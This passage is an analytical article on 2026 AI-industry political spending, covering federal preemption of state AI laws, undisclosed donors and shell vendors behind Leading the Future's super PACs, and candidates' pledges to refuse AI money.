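Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in early March 2026, about a week before the administration was due to name the state laws it considered onerous. They said they were "deeply concerned" that officials were pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to drop AI safety bills, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. They were careful not to blame Trump, and presented state laws as consistent with conservative principles and his own goals. One signer, Thad Claggett of Ohio, planned to ask the White House for its views on his bill.

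Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, went further and promoted an AI "Bill of Rights". His bill would have let parents control their children's access to companion chatbots and made companies tell customers when they were talking to a machine. The state Senate passed it the same week as the letter, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up, saying he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. Levy reported that DeSantis dismissed the idea of leaving AI to the federal government because the federal government wasn't acting.

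The June draft in Congress drew more objections. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, published the same day. Brad Carson of Public First told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling".

### The patchwork argument

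The industry's main argument is that differing state rules would slow American companies down. Andreessen Horowitz, the fund's largest donor, argues in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* that if even a handful of states take different approaches, companies may struggle to offer products across state lines, and customers may turn to suppliers in China or Russia.

Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* quotes Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, who told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that their opponents wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation". Joe Lonsdale also used the word "patchwork" in his CNBC remarks that November.

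A document from the Senate Commerce Committee also argues, on fairness grounds, that no single state should "have the power to set AI rules for the entire country". A developer usually trains one model for all its customers, so it may follow the strictest state's law everywhere. Voters in Ohio would then live under rules written in California that they had no say in.

Defenders of state laws reply that states act because Congress doesn't, and the record supports them. By spring 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced hundreds of AI bills, and The Texas Tribune found that all had languished. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees approved 11 over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

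The dispute over preemption may account for part of the delay. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", while the California Democrat Ted Lieu said members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". Republicans who insist on preemption therefore help create the gap that states say they are filling.

### How far the state laws conflict

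The number of bills exaggerates the patchwork of state AI laws. Jenkins cited a count of nearly 1,100 state AI bills in 2025, but a law firm's tracker listed only 163 state laws that touched on AI even indirectly. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), most state AI laws, such as those that set up study committees, either have little substance or require nothing of the companies that build or use AI models. Penelope Tsernoglou, a Michigan Democrat, argued in Public Citizen's collection that the rules found "across all 50 states" were bans on sexual deepfakes and deception. Jenkins says most states, not all, have restricted deepfakes, but Tsernoglou's point that many of these laws cover the same subjects holds.

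The state laws on the most advanced models are also similar. New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble California's law, and Illinois borrowed from both before adding its audit requirement. The June draft in Congress appears to have drawn on all three, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Where laws differ mainly in strictness, a developer that meets the strictest version of each requirement should satisfy the rest. Complying this way still costs money, but much less than following three contradictory sets of rules.

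Rules on how companies use AI vary more. In 2026 Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon passed restrictions on chatbots, and Colorado and Connecticut also adopted rules on AI in hiring. The industry's complaint is strongest here, because a small company selling a chatbot nationwide would have to study each of these laws with fewer lawyers than OpenAI has. But the leading proposals in Congress would leave most of these rules in place and override state laws on model development, which are the most alike. The June draft covered only the development of models, and the FRONTIER Act exempts state protections for minors and state rules for companies that only use AI.

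The China argument has less evidence behind it. Andreessen Horowitz pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models surprised American investors in January 2025. DeepSeek's success shows that American developers have a serious rival, but it is not evidence that state rules helped DeepSeek, because California, New York and Illinois had not yet passed their laws on advanced models.

The fairness argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the laws conflicting. If New York and Illinois largely copy California, a company's costs may stay low, but California has still written much of the law for everyone else.

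### Whether pressure slowed the states

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies. The increase is weak evidence that the pressure failed, since introducing a bill is easy. The new laws are better evidence, because Republican states such as Idaho and Nebraska passed some of them.

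Elsewhere the White House did stop or delay bills. In Utah, a House committee unanimously approved Fiefia's bill, which would have required AI companies to have child safety protocols, disclose risks and protect whistleblowers. After the administration called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate, the bill quickly died. The Associated Press reported that bills in Louisiana and Missouri stalled because of the administration's resistance. MultiState found that the threat to broadband money had influenced Virginia lawmakers' decision to hold back. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for listing state laws it considered onerous, so states had to guess which ones it would name.

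Colorado is harder to judge. In May its legislature replaced the state's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to tell people when AI is used to help make decisions about them. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original law, Broadband Breakfast reported. Levy was therefore probably mistaken in saying a month later that the White House had given no sign of going to court over a state AI law. The suits may have sped up the change, but Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had also wanted a weaker law.

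Although none of this shows that Leading the Future killed a state bill, its money may have made some lawmakers cautious. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that once an industry has spent heavily on an election, politicians generally "may be afraid of making them angry."

### The April endorsements

On April 23, 2026, the fund entered state legislative races by endorsing 18 Republicans in eight states. It promised a list of Democrats soon, according to The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative* (2026). In mid-August, Jenkins still reported only the 18 Republican endorsements.

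The fund endorsed Perez, the Florida speaker who had blocked DeSantis's bill, and Daniel McCay, a Utah state senator whom Fiefia was challenging in the Republican primary. Both endorsements support the critics' case. McCay had told the Associated Press that Fiefia's bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business" and that he was glad it had died. Both bills had stalled before the endorsements, so the fund was rewarding existing opposition.

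Moffatt told The Hill that "states play a critical role in getting this right". In August another spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Jenkins that AI policy belonged at the federal level and was hard to get right "in piecemeal fashion". The two statements are consistent if the fund mostly wants states to hold back from regulating AI.

The fund's $5 million pledge to Byron Donalds, its candidate for governor of Florida, fits the criticism less well. DeSantis was not running, although Axios described the race as one against him. Donalds said in February that parents and Florida should lead on AI regulation, according to *Byron Donalds Says Parents, Florida Should Lead Regulation of AI* (Bakich, 2026), and he later signalled support for DeSantis's bill. Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026) reported that Hunt was still praising Donalds in August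 for "embracing American innovation". A fund that wanted to block state laws would have had reason to look for another candidate, unless backing the likely winner mattered more.

Fiefia attacked AI super PAC money during his campaign and beat McCay in June. Axios quoted him as saying, "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't." His win shows that a Republican could defy both the White House and the AI industry on AI and still win a primary, though AI was probably not the main reason he won. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), McCay blamed his loss on high prices, property taxes and his bill to subsidise professional hockey in Salt Lake City. Fiefia said voters had talked to him most about affordability, growth and protecting children online.

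### Where preemption stood in late 2026

By the end of November, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. In July, the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflicted. EPIC replied that the agency had no such power.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But on November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption," which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, possibly including an audit rule like Illinois's. Someone would have to decide what counts as more protective, and that is not obvious when, for example, one law requires faster incident reports and another requires stricter audits.

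In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected differing state AI laws to remain in place after the midterms but thought the elections could bring a federal standard. If that standard sets only a minimum that states can exceed, Leading the Future will get a national framework without the uniformity it wanted.

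## Complaints about hidden donors and advertisements that leave out AI

Leading the Future says openly that it wants one national rule for AI, but its advertisements in early 2026 seldom mentioned this. Critics complained about the omission and about the group's nonprofit, Build American AI, whose donors the public could not look up. The amount from undisclosed donors could be large, since about $74 million of the $125 million announced in January did not appear in federal filings.

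### How money passes through a nonprofit

If an investor gives $10 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC must name her in its next FEC report. No public document has to name her if she gives the money to the nonprofit Build American AI instead. The nonprofit can buy advertisements itself or pass the money to a super PAC, which would report Build American AI as the donor without naming the investor. Leading the Future's super PACs have reported no such transfers, but Public First's super PACs got most of their money that way.

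The nonprofit's reporting duties for its own advertisements depend on whether the ads expressly call for a federal candidate's election or defeat. "Elect Jane Smith, who will protect American AI" would count as an independent expenditure, but "Jane Smith is protecting American AI, so call and thank her" is an issue ad and generally would not. A nonprofit that buys the first kind must report the spending to the FEC and name donors who gave for political purposes, but not those who gave for its general work.

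NOTUS left out one exception when it explained this wording test. A group that spends more than $10,000 on television or radio advertisements naming a federal candidate must report them if they reach that candidate's voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. This applies even if the advertisements contain no appeal to vote. But the rule does not cover online advertisements, and donors to the group's general budget can still be anonymous.

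Timing also limits what voters can find out. Super PACs report large advertising purchases within a day or two but name their donors only in periodic reports. Andreessen Horowitz's February gift became public in mid-April, after Texas, North Carolina and Illinois had held their primaries. Nonprofits report even later. If Build American AI uses the calendar year, its 2025 tax return was due in May 2026, though that deadline could be extended to mid-November, after the election. Its 2026 return is not due until May 2027. Neither return will disclose its donors' names to the public.

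Voters can learn a little from the advertising archives that Google and Meta publish. Transformer used them to show that Build American AI had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March on advertisements that collected sign-ups. The group then promoted the 500,000 people on its list as "grassroots" supporters. A list that cost about a dollar a name is weak evidence of a popular movement, although advocacy groups often recruit this way and the people on it chose to sign up.

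The archives do not include private payments to influencers. According to the newsletter Obsolete, marketing agencies working on behalf of Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI progress as a threat. The agencies approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, and she exposed the campaign in WIRED in May. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) complained that viewers were not told who had paid, and that the vendors had sought out "left-of-center" influencers.

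In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, which connects the group to only one of the campaigns. Model Republic linked other campaigns to Innovation Council Action, the pro-Trump group that had promised to spend $100 million. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found no information about that group's donors either.

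Anonymity would do little to protect the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz from harassment, because they had already given tens of millions of dollars under their own names. Protecting donors from harassment is the usual defence of anonymous giving, and the worry is reasonable in AI politics, since someone attacked the property of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2026.

Obsolete reported that Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a June text message to a Transformer journalist. OpenAI denied it, and had already told WIRED that it had "not provided funding or any other support" to the nonprofit or the super PAC. Leamer may have been using the company's name loosely to mean Greg Brockman, but outsiders cannot tell without a list of donors.

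### Advertisements about everything else

In February 2026, NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* found no reference to AI in the advertisements that the two networks' super PACs had run so far in the first congressional primaries.

Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, was spending more than $1 million each to support Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, two former members of Congress from Illinois. Its advertisements praised their votes for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The Republican arm, American Mission, spent $500,000 each on biographical advertisements for Chris Gober in Texas and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina.

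Public First did the same. Its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, and presented her as fighting immigration raids and Trump. When it defended Alex Bores against Think Big's attacks over Palantir, it blamed "right-wing billionaires" who "prop up ICE raids".

NBC's finding was slightly too broad. Think Big's first advertisement against Bores, in December, had attacked his support for AI regulation, and Public First's nonprofit was running advertisements about AI bills by February. Leading the Future's nonprofit was likewise responsible for advertising on AI policy, while its super PACs, whose donors were public, mostly advertised on other subjects. Voters therefore rarely saw advertisements that made their purpose clear from groups that disclosed their donors.

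A super PAC wants its candidate to win, so its advertisements talk about whatever moves voters, even if that leaves out its own issue, and it expects the winner to support its policy later. NBC News pointed out that groups concerned with Israel, crypto and the environment have long done this. Public First's Brad Carson told NBC that "AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind", and said that worries about the cost of living and corruption were "inseparable from AI". Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that the network picked candidates using a questionnaire and their public records, and that the debate over AI was "still in its infancy".

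This approach can lead one network to send opposite messages. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative site Bellingcat. A Think Big advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, an advertisement called Gober, whom American Mission supported, a "MAGA warrior". Both descriptions may be accurate, but the network plainly did not choose its candidates for their views on MAGA, and a voter persuaded by either advertisement might have wanted to know that.

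Usamah Andrabi of Justice Democrats, a group that supports left-wing candidates, made the complaint against both networks. His *AI Is the New AIPAC* (2026) objected to "opaquely named super PACs" and used Foushee's race as its main example. Her opponent, Nida Allam, wanted a federal ban on new AI data centres. Foushee, who won, opposed a ban. The advertisements for Foushee did not mention this difference, although a proposed data centre was already causing a dispute in the district.

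Andrabi was not neutral, because Justice Democrats had backed Allam. He was also wrong to call Jobs and Democracy "Anthropic's super PAC", since Anthropic had barred Public First from spending its gift on elections. But his example is a good one, because the candidates disagreed about AI on a question that mattered locally, and an AI group spent heavily to help one of them without mentioning the issue. Voters could still learn about it because Allam campaigned on it and Justice Democrats ran a digital advertisement about Foushee's AI support.

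The Texas Tribune found that many candidates backed by AI super PACs expressed approval of the technology on their campaign websites. Gober, for example, promised "smart investments in American AI infrastructure". But advertisements also reach voters who never visit those websites, and American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising on Gober's behalf in the primary.

### The Delaware companies

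In May, Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog that seeks stricter campaign finance rules, filed an FEC complaint accusing Think Big and American Mission of hiding who made their advertisements and did their other work. The complaint was about the businesses that Leading the Future paid, not its donors.

By the end of April, Think Big had paid $6.5 million, or 97 percent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid about $4.2 million, or 95 percent, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and had no website. Campaign Legal Center could find only one other client for either company, a Florida committee funded by Leading the Future, which also paid Summit Ridge. Yet the super PACs reported that these new companies did an unusually wide range of work, which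 in Lantern's case included polling, research, television advertising, direct mail and text messages.

Federal law requires a political committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, along with the date, amount and purpose. It does not usually have to list the subcontractors that its vendors hire. The FEC set out that exception in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, because the campaign's media firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail these tests, so the super PACs should have named the businesses that did the work.

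The FEC has enforced the rule before. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, paid a phone-bank company through his media firm because the company had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to pay an Iowa state senator for his support. In both cases, the campaign settled with the FEC.

In a more recent case, however, three commissioners voted in 2022 to dismiss the complaint. Campaign Legal Center (2022) had accused Trump's committees of hiding hundreds of millions of dollars in payments behind two firms affiliated with his campaign. The commissioners said a committee must name the final recipient only if the company it pays directly is "merely a conduit". Campaign Legal Center considers that reading wrong and was still fighting the dismissal in court when it filed the complaint about the AI super PACs.

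Lantern and Summit Ridge could break the rule even on the narrower reading if they do no work and just pass the money on, but nobody has shown that they do. Campaign Legal Center acknowledged that public records do not show whether either company has its own officers or employees. It also could not name a hidden vendor, whereas the FEC knew who had received the money in the Jenkins and Bachmann cases. The matching dates, mailboxes and client lists seem suspicious enough to justify an investigation, but they do not prove a violation.

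The gifts listed in the complaint add up to its figure of "over $125 million" only because it counts Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million twice. This error does not affect the legal argument.

Vendors' names can help people detect illegal coordination between a super PAC and a candidate by showing whether both use the same consultants. The reports also do not show whether the network's own organisers profit from its spending. For example, the public would not know if Summit Ridge hired Zac Moffatt's consulting firm as a subcontractor.

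Much more money went through the two companies after May. In October, The Intercept put the total at more than $30 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of that investigation, lists $17.4 million for Summit Ridge and $21.3 million for Lantern, a total of $38.7 million. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at Campaign Legal Center, suggested that the real vendors might not "want to be identified in FEC reports". Consultants who also work for candidates critical of AI would have a reason to stay unnamed, but this is speculation.

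Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept, though it had earlier told WIRED that its tactics were legal. The FEC had too few commissioners to act on complaints, so the allegation remained untested as of late October.

### The anonymous accounts

In June, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, published an investigation into anonymous accounts on X. Obsolete reported that they had connected Build American AI to the accounts "Doomers are dumb," which mocked people who worry about AI, and "John Doomer," which posed as one of them.

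Some of John Doomer's posts were menacing. One, posted two weeks before the attack on Altman's property, showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Others, such as boasts about mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog data centres' cooling systems, read more like parody.

The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* went further than the evidence it described. Its headline said the super PAC had funded the accounts, but the text said only that they were "tied to people connected to" it. It also said that Josh Vlasto and OpenAI executive Jason Kwon had amplified the content. Sharing a post suggests approval, but it does not show who wrote or paid for it.

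The "false flag" charge also depends on motive. If people working for the network ran John Doomer, they probably wanted to make AI-safety advocates look dangerous or ridiculous. Figures associated with the super PAC had blamed similar language for the attacks on Altman, so running the account would be seriously hypocritical. But neither Obsolete nor the Tech Oversight Project described a payment for the account or an instruction to create it, or offered evidence that its posts influenced the attacker.

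The denial that Obsolete quoted from Leading the Future was about an earlier episode. In April, Johnston had reported that a contractor paid by Build American AI was using AI-generated "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future said a vendor had used the platform "without our knowledge" and that it had ended its relationship with the vendor. That may be true, but a group that works through contractors is responsible for choosing and supervising them.

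OpenAI has denied any corporate affiliation with the network. In June, it said it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations", and that the Brockmans had given as individuals. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, had helped set up the super PAC but told WIRED he was not involved in its daily work. His early role makes the separation less complete than OpenAI's statement suggests, but it is not evidence that he or the company knew about the accounts.

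## Campaigns to refuse the industry's money

Some critics wanted candidates to refuse all support from the AI industry. Campaigns can return donations, but Leading the Future mostly helped candidates by having its super PACs buy advertisements, which candidates cannot refuse.

### Donations from Palantir employees

The first Democrats to give money away in this period were reacting to Palantir's work for the immigration agency ICE, not to the AI fund. In December 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois congressman running for the Senate, gave $29,300 to immigrant rights groups, according to the Daily Herald's *Krishnamoorthi donates campaign cash from Trump adviser Shyam Sankar*. This was the total he had received since 2015 from Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. The Chicago Sun-Times had just reported that Krishnamoorthi had accepted more than $90,000 from prominent Trump donors,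 so he gave up less than a third of that money.

Juliana Stratton, Illinois's lieutenant governor and one of Krishnamoorthi's rivals, attacked him over Sankar's gifts in a debate early in 2026, Wright reported. Krishnamoorthi replied that he had donated the money when it came to his attention. That was apparently when the newspaper wrote about it.

On February 9, Senator John Hickenlooper and Representative Jason Crow, both Colorado Democrats, said they would do the same after The Colorado Sun (2026) asked about their donors. Purge Palantir, a database activists had recently published, listed $59,700 in Palantir-linked gifts to Crow and $51,507 to Hickenlooper. The Gazette's *Hickenlooper, Crow plan to donate campaign cash from Palantir execs* (2026) gives slightly lower figures from the same database, but the combined total exceeds $100,000 either way. Their spokesmen said both had stopped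 accepting such gifts in March 2025, when Palantir announced a $30 million contract to build a surveillance platform for ICE.

Pat Ryan, a New York congressman, had gone further the week before by giving up donations from officials at any company with an ICE contract. Ro Khanna gave away about $49,000 and pledged to refuse all future donations from Palantir employees, according to longform.social. The Colorado Democratic Party had already spent the $3,300 it received from Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, but said it would take no more from him.

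All of this was money that individuals had given directly to politicians or their committees, not super PAC spending. The Colorado Sun did not name Joe Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder who backs Leading the Future, among the donors to either Hickenlooper or Crow.

### What a pledge can cover

A campaign can return a direct donation or give the same amount to charity. It never receives the money spent on an independent expenditure, so it has nothing to return. A candidate can publicly ask the super PAC to stop spending, but the super PAC can ignore the request.

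Candidates who promise to refuse AI money can turn down direct gifts. They can also avoid endorsements by declining to fill in the group's questionnaire and rejecting any endorsement that comes anyway. They cannot refuse the group's advertisements, where most of the money goes, but they can publicly disavow them.

The People's Pledge is meant to back disavowal with a financial penalty. The American Prospect (2026) explained that candidates who sign it agree to give campaign funds to charity when outside groups advertise in their race. They owe 50 percent of the cost of advertising by a registered political committee, or 75 percent if the money comes from a "dark-money super PAC". This gives signers a reason to want the advertisements stopped. Elizabeth Warren and her Republican opponent, Scott Brown, used the pledge in their 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, and outside spending on targeted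 advertisements fell significantly.

The arrangement works best if both sides sign. In March 2026 Brad Lander signed it in New York's 10th district and challenged Dan Goldman, the Democratic incumbent, to join him. Goldman offered instead to stop all negative messaging and denounce super PAC spending, which would not have put any of his campaign's money at risk. He also accused Lander of benefiting from the Working Families Party, which has its own super PAC.

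Heavy outside spending could also make the pledge unaffordable. Micah Lasher, the main rival of Alex Bores in the neighbouring 12th district, would have owed charity at least $4 million if the pledge had applied there and Think Big's attacks on Bores had counted as help for Lasher. Few House campaigns could pay that much. A hostile group could even drain a signer's funds by advertising in the signer's favour.

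Groups can also get around a refusal. Denise Powell, a congressional candidate in Nebraska, rejected support from Democratic Majority for Israel, and the group moved its advertising purchase to another organisation, the Prospect reported.

### The calls to refuse

On March 26, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, wrote on X that politicians, "especially Dems", "should pledge not to take AI money". Latin Times (2026) reproduced the post, in which she said the industry was "buying up influence ahead of the midterms" and that Democrats who took its money would "lose authority and trust". She did not define "AI money". Read literally, her pledge would not apply to a candidate whom Leading the Future supported only with advertisements.

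She also did not say whether it covered Anthropic's side. Two days earlier, Usamah Andrabi of Justice Democrats had insisted that the side should make no difference. Andrabi called any candidate backed by an AI super PAC "complicit in Trump's warmongering", however they voted. That is too harsh, since it blames candidates for spending they may not have wanted and could not prevent.

Senator Bernie Sanders broadened the demand in May while promoting his bill to abolish super PACs. He called on Democrats to refuse all super PAC money, especially from AI groups, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026).

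Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, predicted in an MS NOW interview on August 6 that Leading the Future and its donors would soon be "as toxic as AIPAC is today", Common Dreams reported. The super PAC of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, has spent millions against Democrats critical of Israel's government. Casar thought a clear stand would win voters over "even if it means we don't win over all the money".

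The comparison with AIPAC is useful but imperfect. AIPAC also has an ordinary PAC that gives to candidates, so candidates can actually refuse its money. Andrabi says the stigma has led AIPAC to work through shell PACs. If Leading the Future became equally unpopular, it might also hide more of its spending.

On the day of the interview, Casar also introduced a bill to tax large AI companies and fund jobs for laid-off workers. One of his two partners on the bill was Valerie Foushee, whom Public First had supported in her North Carolina primary. Casar evidently did not treat support from that network as disqualifying. Foushee's involvement is some evidence against Andrabi's assumption that politicians obey the AI super PACs that support them, although Public First favours regulation.

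Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri made a similar appeal in an April interview with the Financial Times. According to AI Directory's summary, he said his party should refuse help from political groups funded by technology founders and big companies because the donors expect lawmakers to follow their agenda. He also warned that Congress would suffer politically if it failed to regulate AI.

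Hawley and the Democrats shared several reasons for refusing the industry's money. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) had reported in January that he worried about lost jobs, rising electricity bills and children using chatbots, all concerns also raised on the left. Progressives also cited the donors' ties to Trump and to ICE, an argument that would be an odd one to make to Republicans. They tended to object to super PACs in general, while Hawley reportedly objected to groups promoting the AI industry.

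Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Public First's July campaign for Republicans included more than $7 million in advertisements for conservatives who backed AI rules, among them Hawley. He was not up for election that year. Public First's largest known donor is Anthropic, so its money comes close to the kind Hawley has said Republicans should refuse.

### The letter of April 15

In early April, Leading the Future (LTF) endorsed several House Democrats. On April 15, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 13 other groups wrote to five of them: Yvette Clarke of New York, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The signers, who included Common Cause, Friends of the Earth US, Oakland Privacy and several children's safety groups, asked the five to show leadership by "rejecting LTF's endorsement of your candidacy".

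The letter relied heavily on the donors' politics. It described Leading the Future as "funded by Donald Trump's biggest backers" and said preemption would remove protections for children, creators and consumers while concentrating power in Trump's hands. Its description of the donors is fair for the Brockmans and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. But the letter also said more than $50 million had come from Trump's allies "atop OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz", which overstated Palantir's part. The only known donor with a tie to Palantir was Lonsdale, whose company gave a tiny share of the total.

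The only known reply came from Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley. He did not answer when San José Spotlight asked if he would reject the endorsement, but his spokesperson said the office did not expect any money from the group. Liccardo would accept preemption only after Congress set rules on transparency, child safety and the risks of AI agents. Khanna defended him as "principled, independent, thoughtful" and said the broader problem was money in politics.

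Liccardo had already set a limit on the group's support, though not the one the letter wanted. The Information's *How One Silicon Valley Congressman is Trying Get AI Mega Money Out* reported that his staff first heard about the endorsement from a reporter. A staffer then texted Leading the Future that the campaign was fine with the endorsement but did not want financial support. Liccardo said that because the group was not spending in his race, nobody could claim that "Sam's doing their bidding".

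This was easy for him because he held a very safe seat and did not need the advertisements. He also did not object to technology money in smaller amounts. His political committee accepts up to $5,000 each from employees of companies including Google and OpenAI, and helps other Democrats meet donors in Silicon Valley.

### Val Hoyle's two answers

On May 8, about three weeks after the letter, Leading the Future endorsed three more House Democrats: Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. All three had said AI needed regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

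Hoyle at first seemed to distance herself from the super PAC. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* quotes her as saying she supported innovation "but not at the cost of people's well-being", and her spokesman said she had not sought the endorsement. Shortly after Transformer asked the super PAC for comment, she sent a new statement, which she then revised several times. In the last version, she said Leading the Future was building "a broader coalition around AI regulation" and that she would not ignore the industry. The timing looks bad, but Transformer did not report that the group pressed her to change her answer.

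Hoyle's spokesman also said the endorsement followed a questionnaire she had filled in for Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, which makes it harder to call the support wholly unsolicited. He added that there were "no finances to necessarily reject here", because Leading the Future had not given the campaign anything or, to his knowledge, spent on it. By then Think Big had reported $292,419 in advertising for her. Transformer acknowledged that her team may not have known the two groups were connected.

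According to Transformer, Hoyle would have been the first candidate to publicly distance herself from a Leading the Future endorsement if she had kept to her first answer. Menendez's office did not respond, and a spokesman for Torres did not answer specific questions.

Illinois state house candidate Paul Kendrick told the Chicago Tribune that he did not want support from Meta's super PAC. Jack Schlossberg, one of Bores's opponents, advertised that he took no AI PAC money, although Ron Conway, who funds one of Leading the Future's affiliates, had donated directly to his campaign. Schlossberg's claim was accurate, but the effect of such a pledge depends on whether it covers committees, companies or the people behind them.

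### AI Money Watch

Voters can hold a candidate to a promise to refuse the industry's money only if they know who is spending. On June 10 the progressive group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, a website that uses FEC filings to show Leading the Future's spending in each race. The site also marks the candidates the network has endorsed and lets visitors share the information on social media, according to Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026). Common Dreams reported that the site covered 21 races and 13 endorsements at launch.

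The site makes scattered filings much easier to use, but it covers only one side. According to Cooper, Demand Progress had limited resources and considered Anthropic somewhat less harmful, so it left out the network the company supports. A voter in Foushee's district would have learned nothing from the site about the AI money behind her. FEC data also omits state races and most of what Build American AI spends. The $70 million the site listed as the Leading the Future network's cash at the start of 2026 came from the fund's own claim, not from filings.

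Its numbers also go out of date quickly. On launch day Cooper, who had seen a preview, put the spending against Bores at $3.6 million, while Common Dreams put it at $5.7 million. Think Big had already notified the FEC of more spending than either figure.

Cooper also wrote that Torres "has taken" $982,688 from Leading the Future. The money paid for outside advertisements, so Torres never received it. Colin McGlynn, an adviser at Demand Progress, similarly said that politicians who "take the money" from opponents of regulation lose credibility. Saying that Torres took the money makes him responsible for a decision that was legally the super PAC's, though critics can reasonably ask why it spent nearly $1 million on him and whether he welcomed the spending.

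### Why many candidates did not sign

Candidates who refuse corporate money spend more time fundraising. House Democrats who refuse it told NOTUS for *The Struggle of Being a No-Corporate-PAC-Money Democrat* (2026) that they or their staff spent roughly 10 to 20 hours a week calling individual donors. Emily Randall of Washington refused corporate PAC money in her first race for Congress but began accepting it after she won, partly to help colleagues in closer districts.

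Super PACs can make it harder for candidates to refuse industry money. Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, said that AIPAC, AI and crypto groups wanted her out of Congress, and that they would support a primary challenger against her if she didn't have enough money in the bank. "It's really hard to beat $30 million," she said. A candidate who refuses small corporate gifts on principle has less money to answer a large campaign by an outside group.

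Pledges to refuse direct donations also have gaps. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that corporate money can still reach signers through leadership PACs, which politicians use to support one another. Daniel Lobo-Lewis, whose group runs an anti-corruption pledge, told the outlet that candidates should address direct corporate donations first and super PACs last. An earlier pledge, No Big Tech Money, gave signers one week to return a forbidden donation or be removed from the list, but its organisers could not monitor every donation and relied on tips.

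Lobo-Lewis also helped start the AI Pact, which had more than 15 signers by August, according to a WIRED article carried by Fast Feed. The promises WIRED described are about policy, such as mandatory safety reviews and an end to tax breaks for data centres, so a candidate could apparently keep all of them while a super PAC spent millions on the race.

### Whether voters punish the support

Polls suggest that voters would hold industry backing against a candidate. Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), a repost of a Politico article, described a survey in which respondents were much less likely to choose candidates backed by a group that wanted looser AI rules. Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, found that Democrats who took corporate PAC money did significantly worse against a Republican than those who refused it, NOTUS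 reported. The second finding is about direct corporate contributions, so it may not apply to advertising a candidate never requested.

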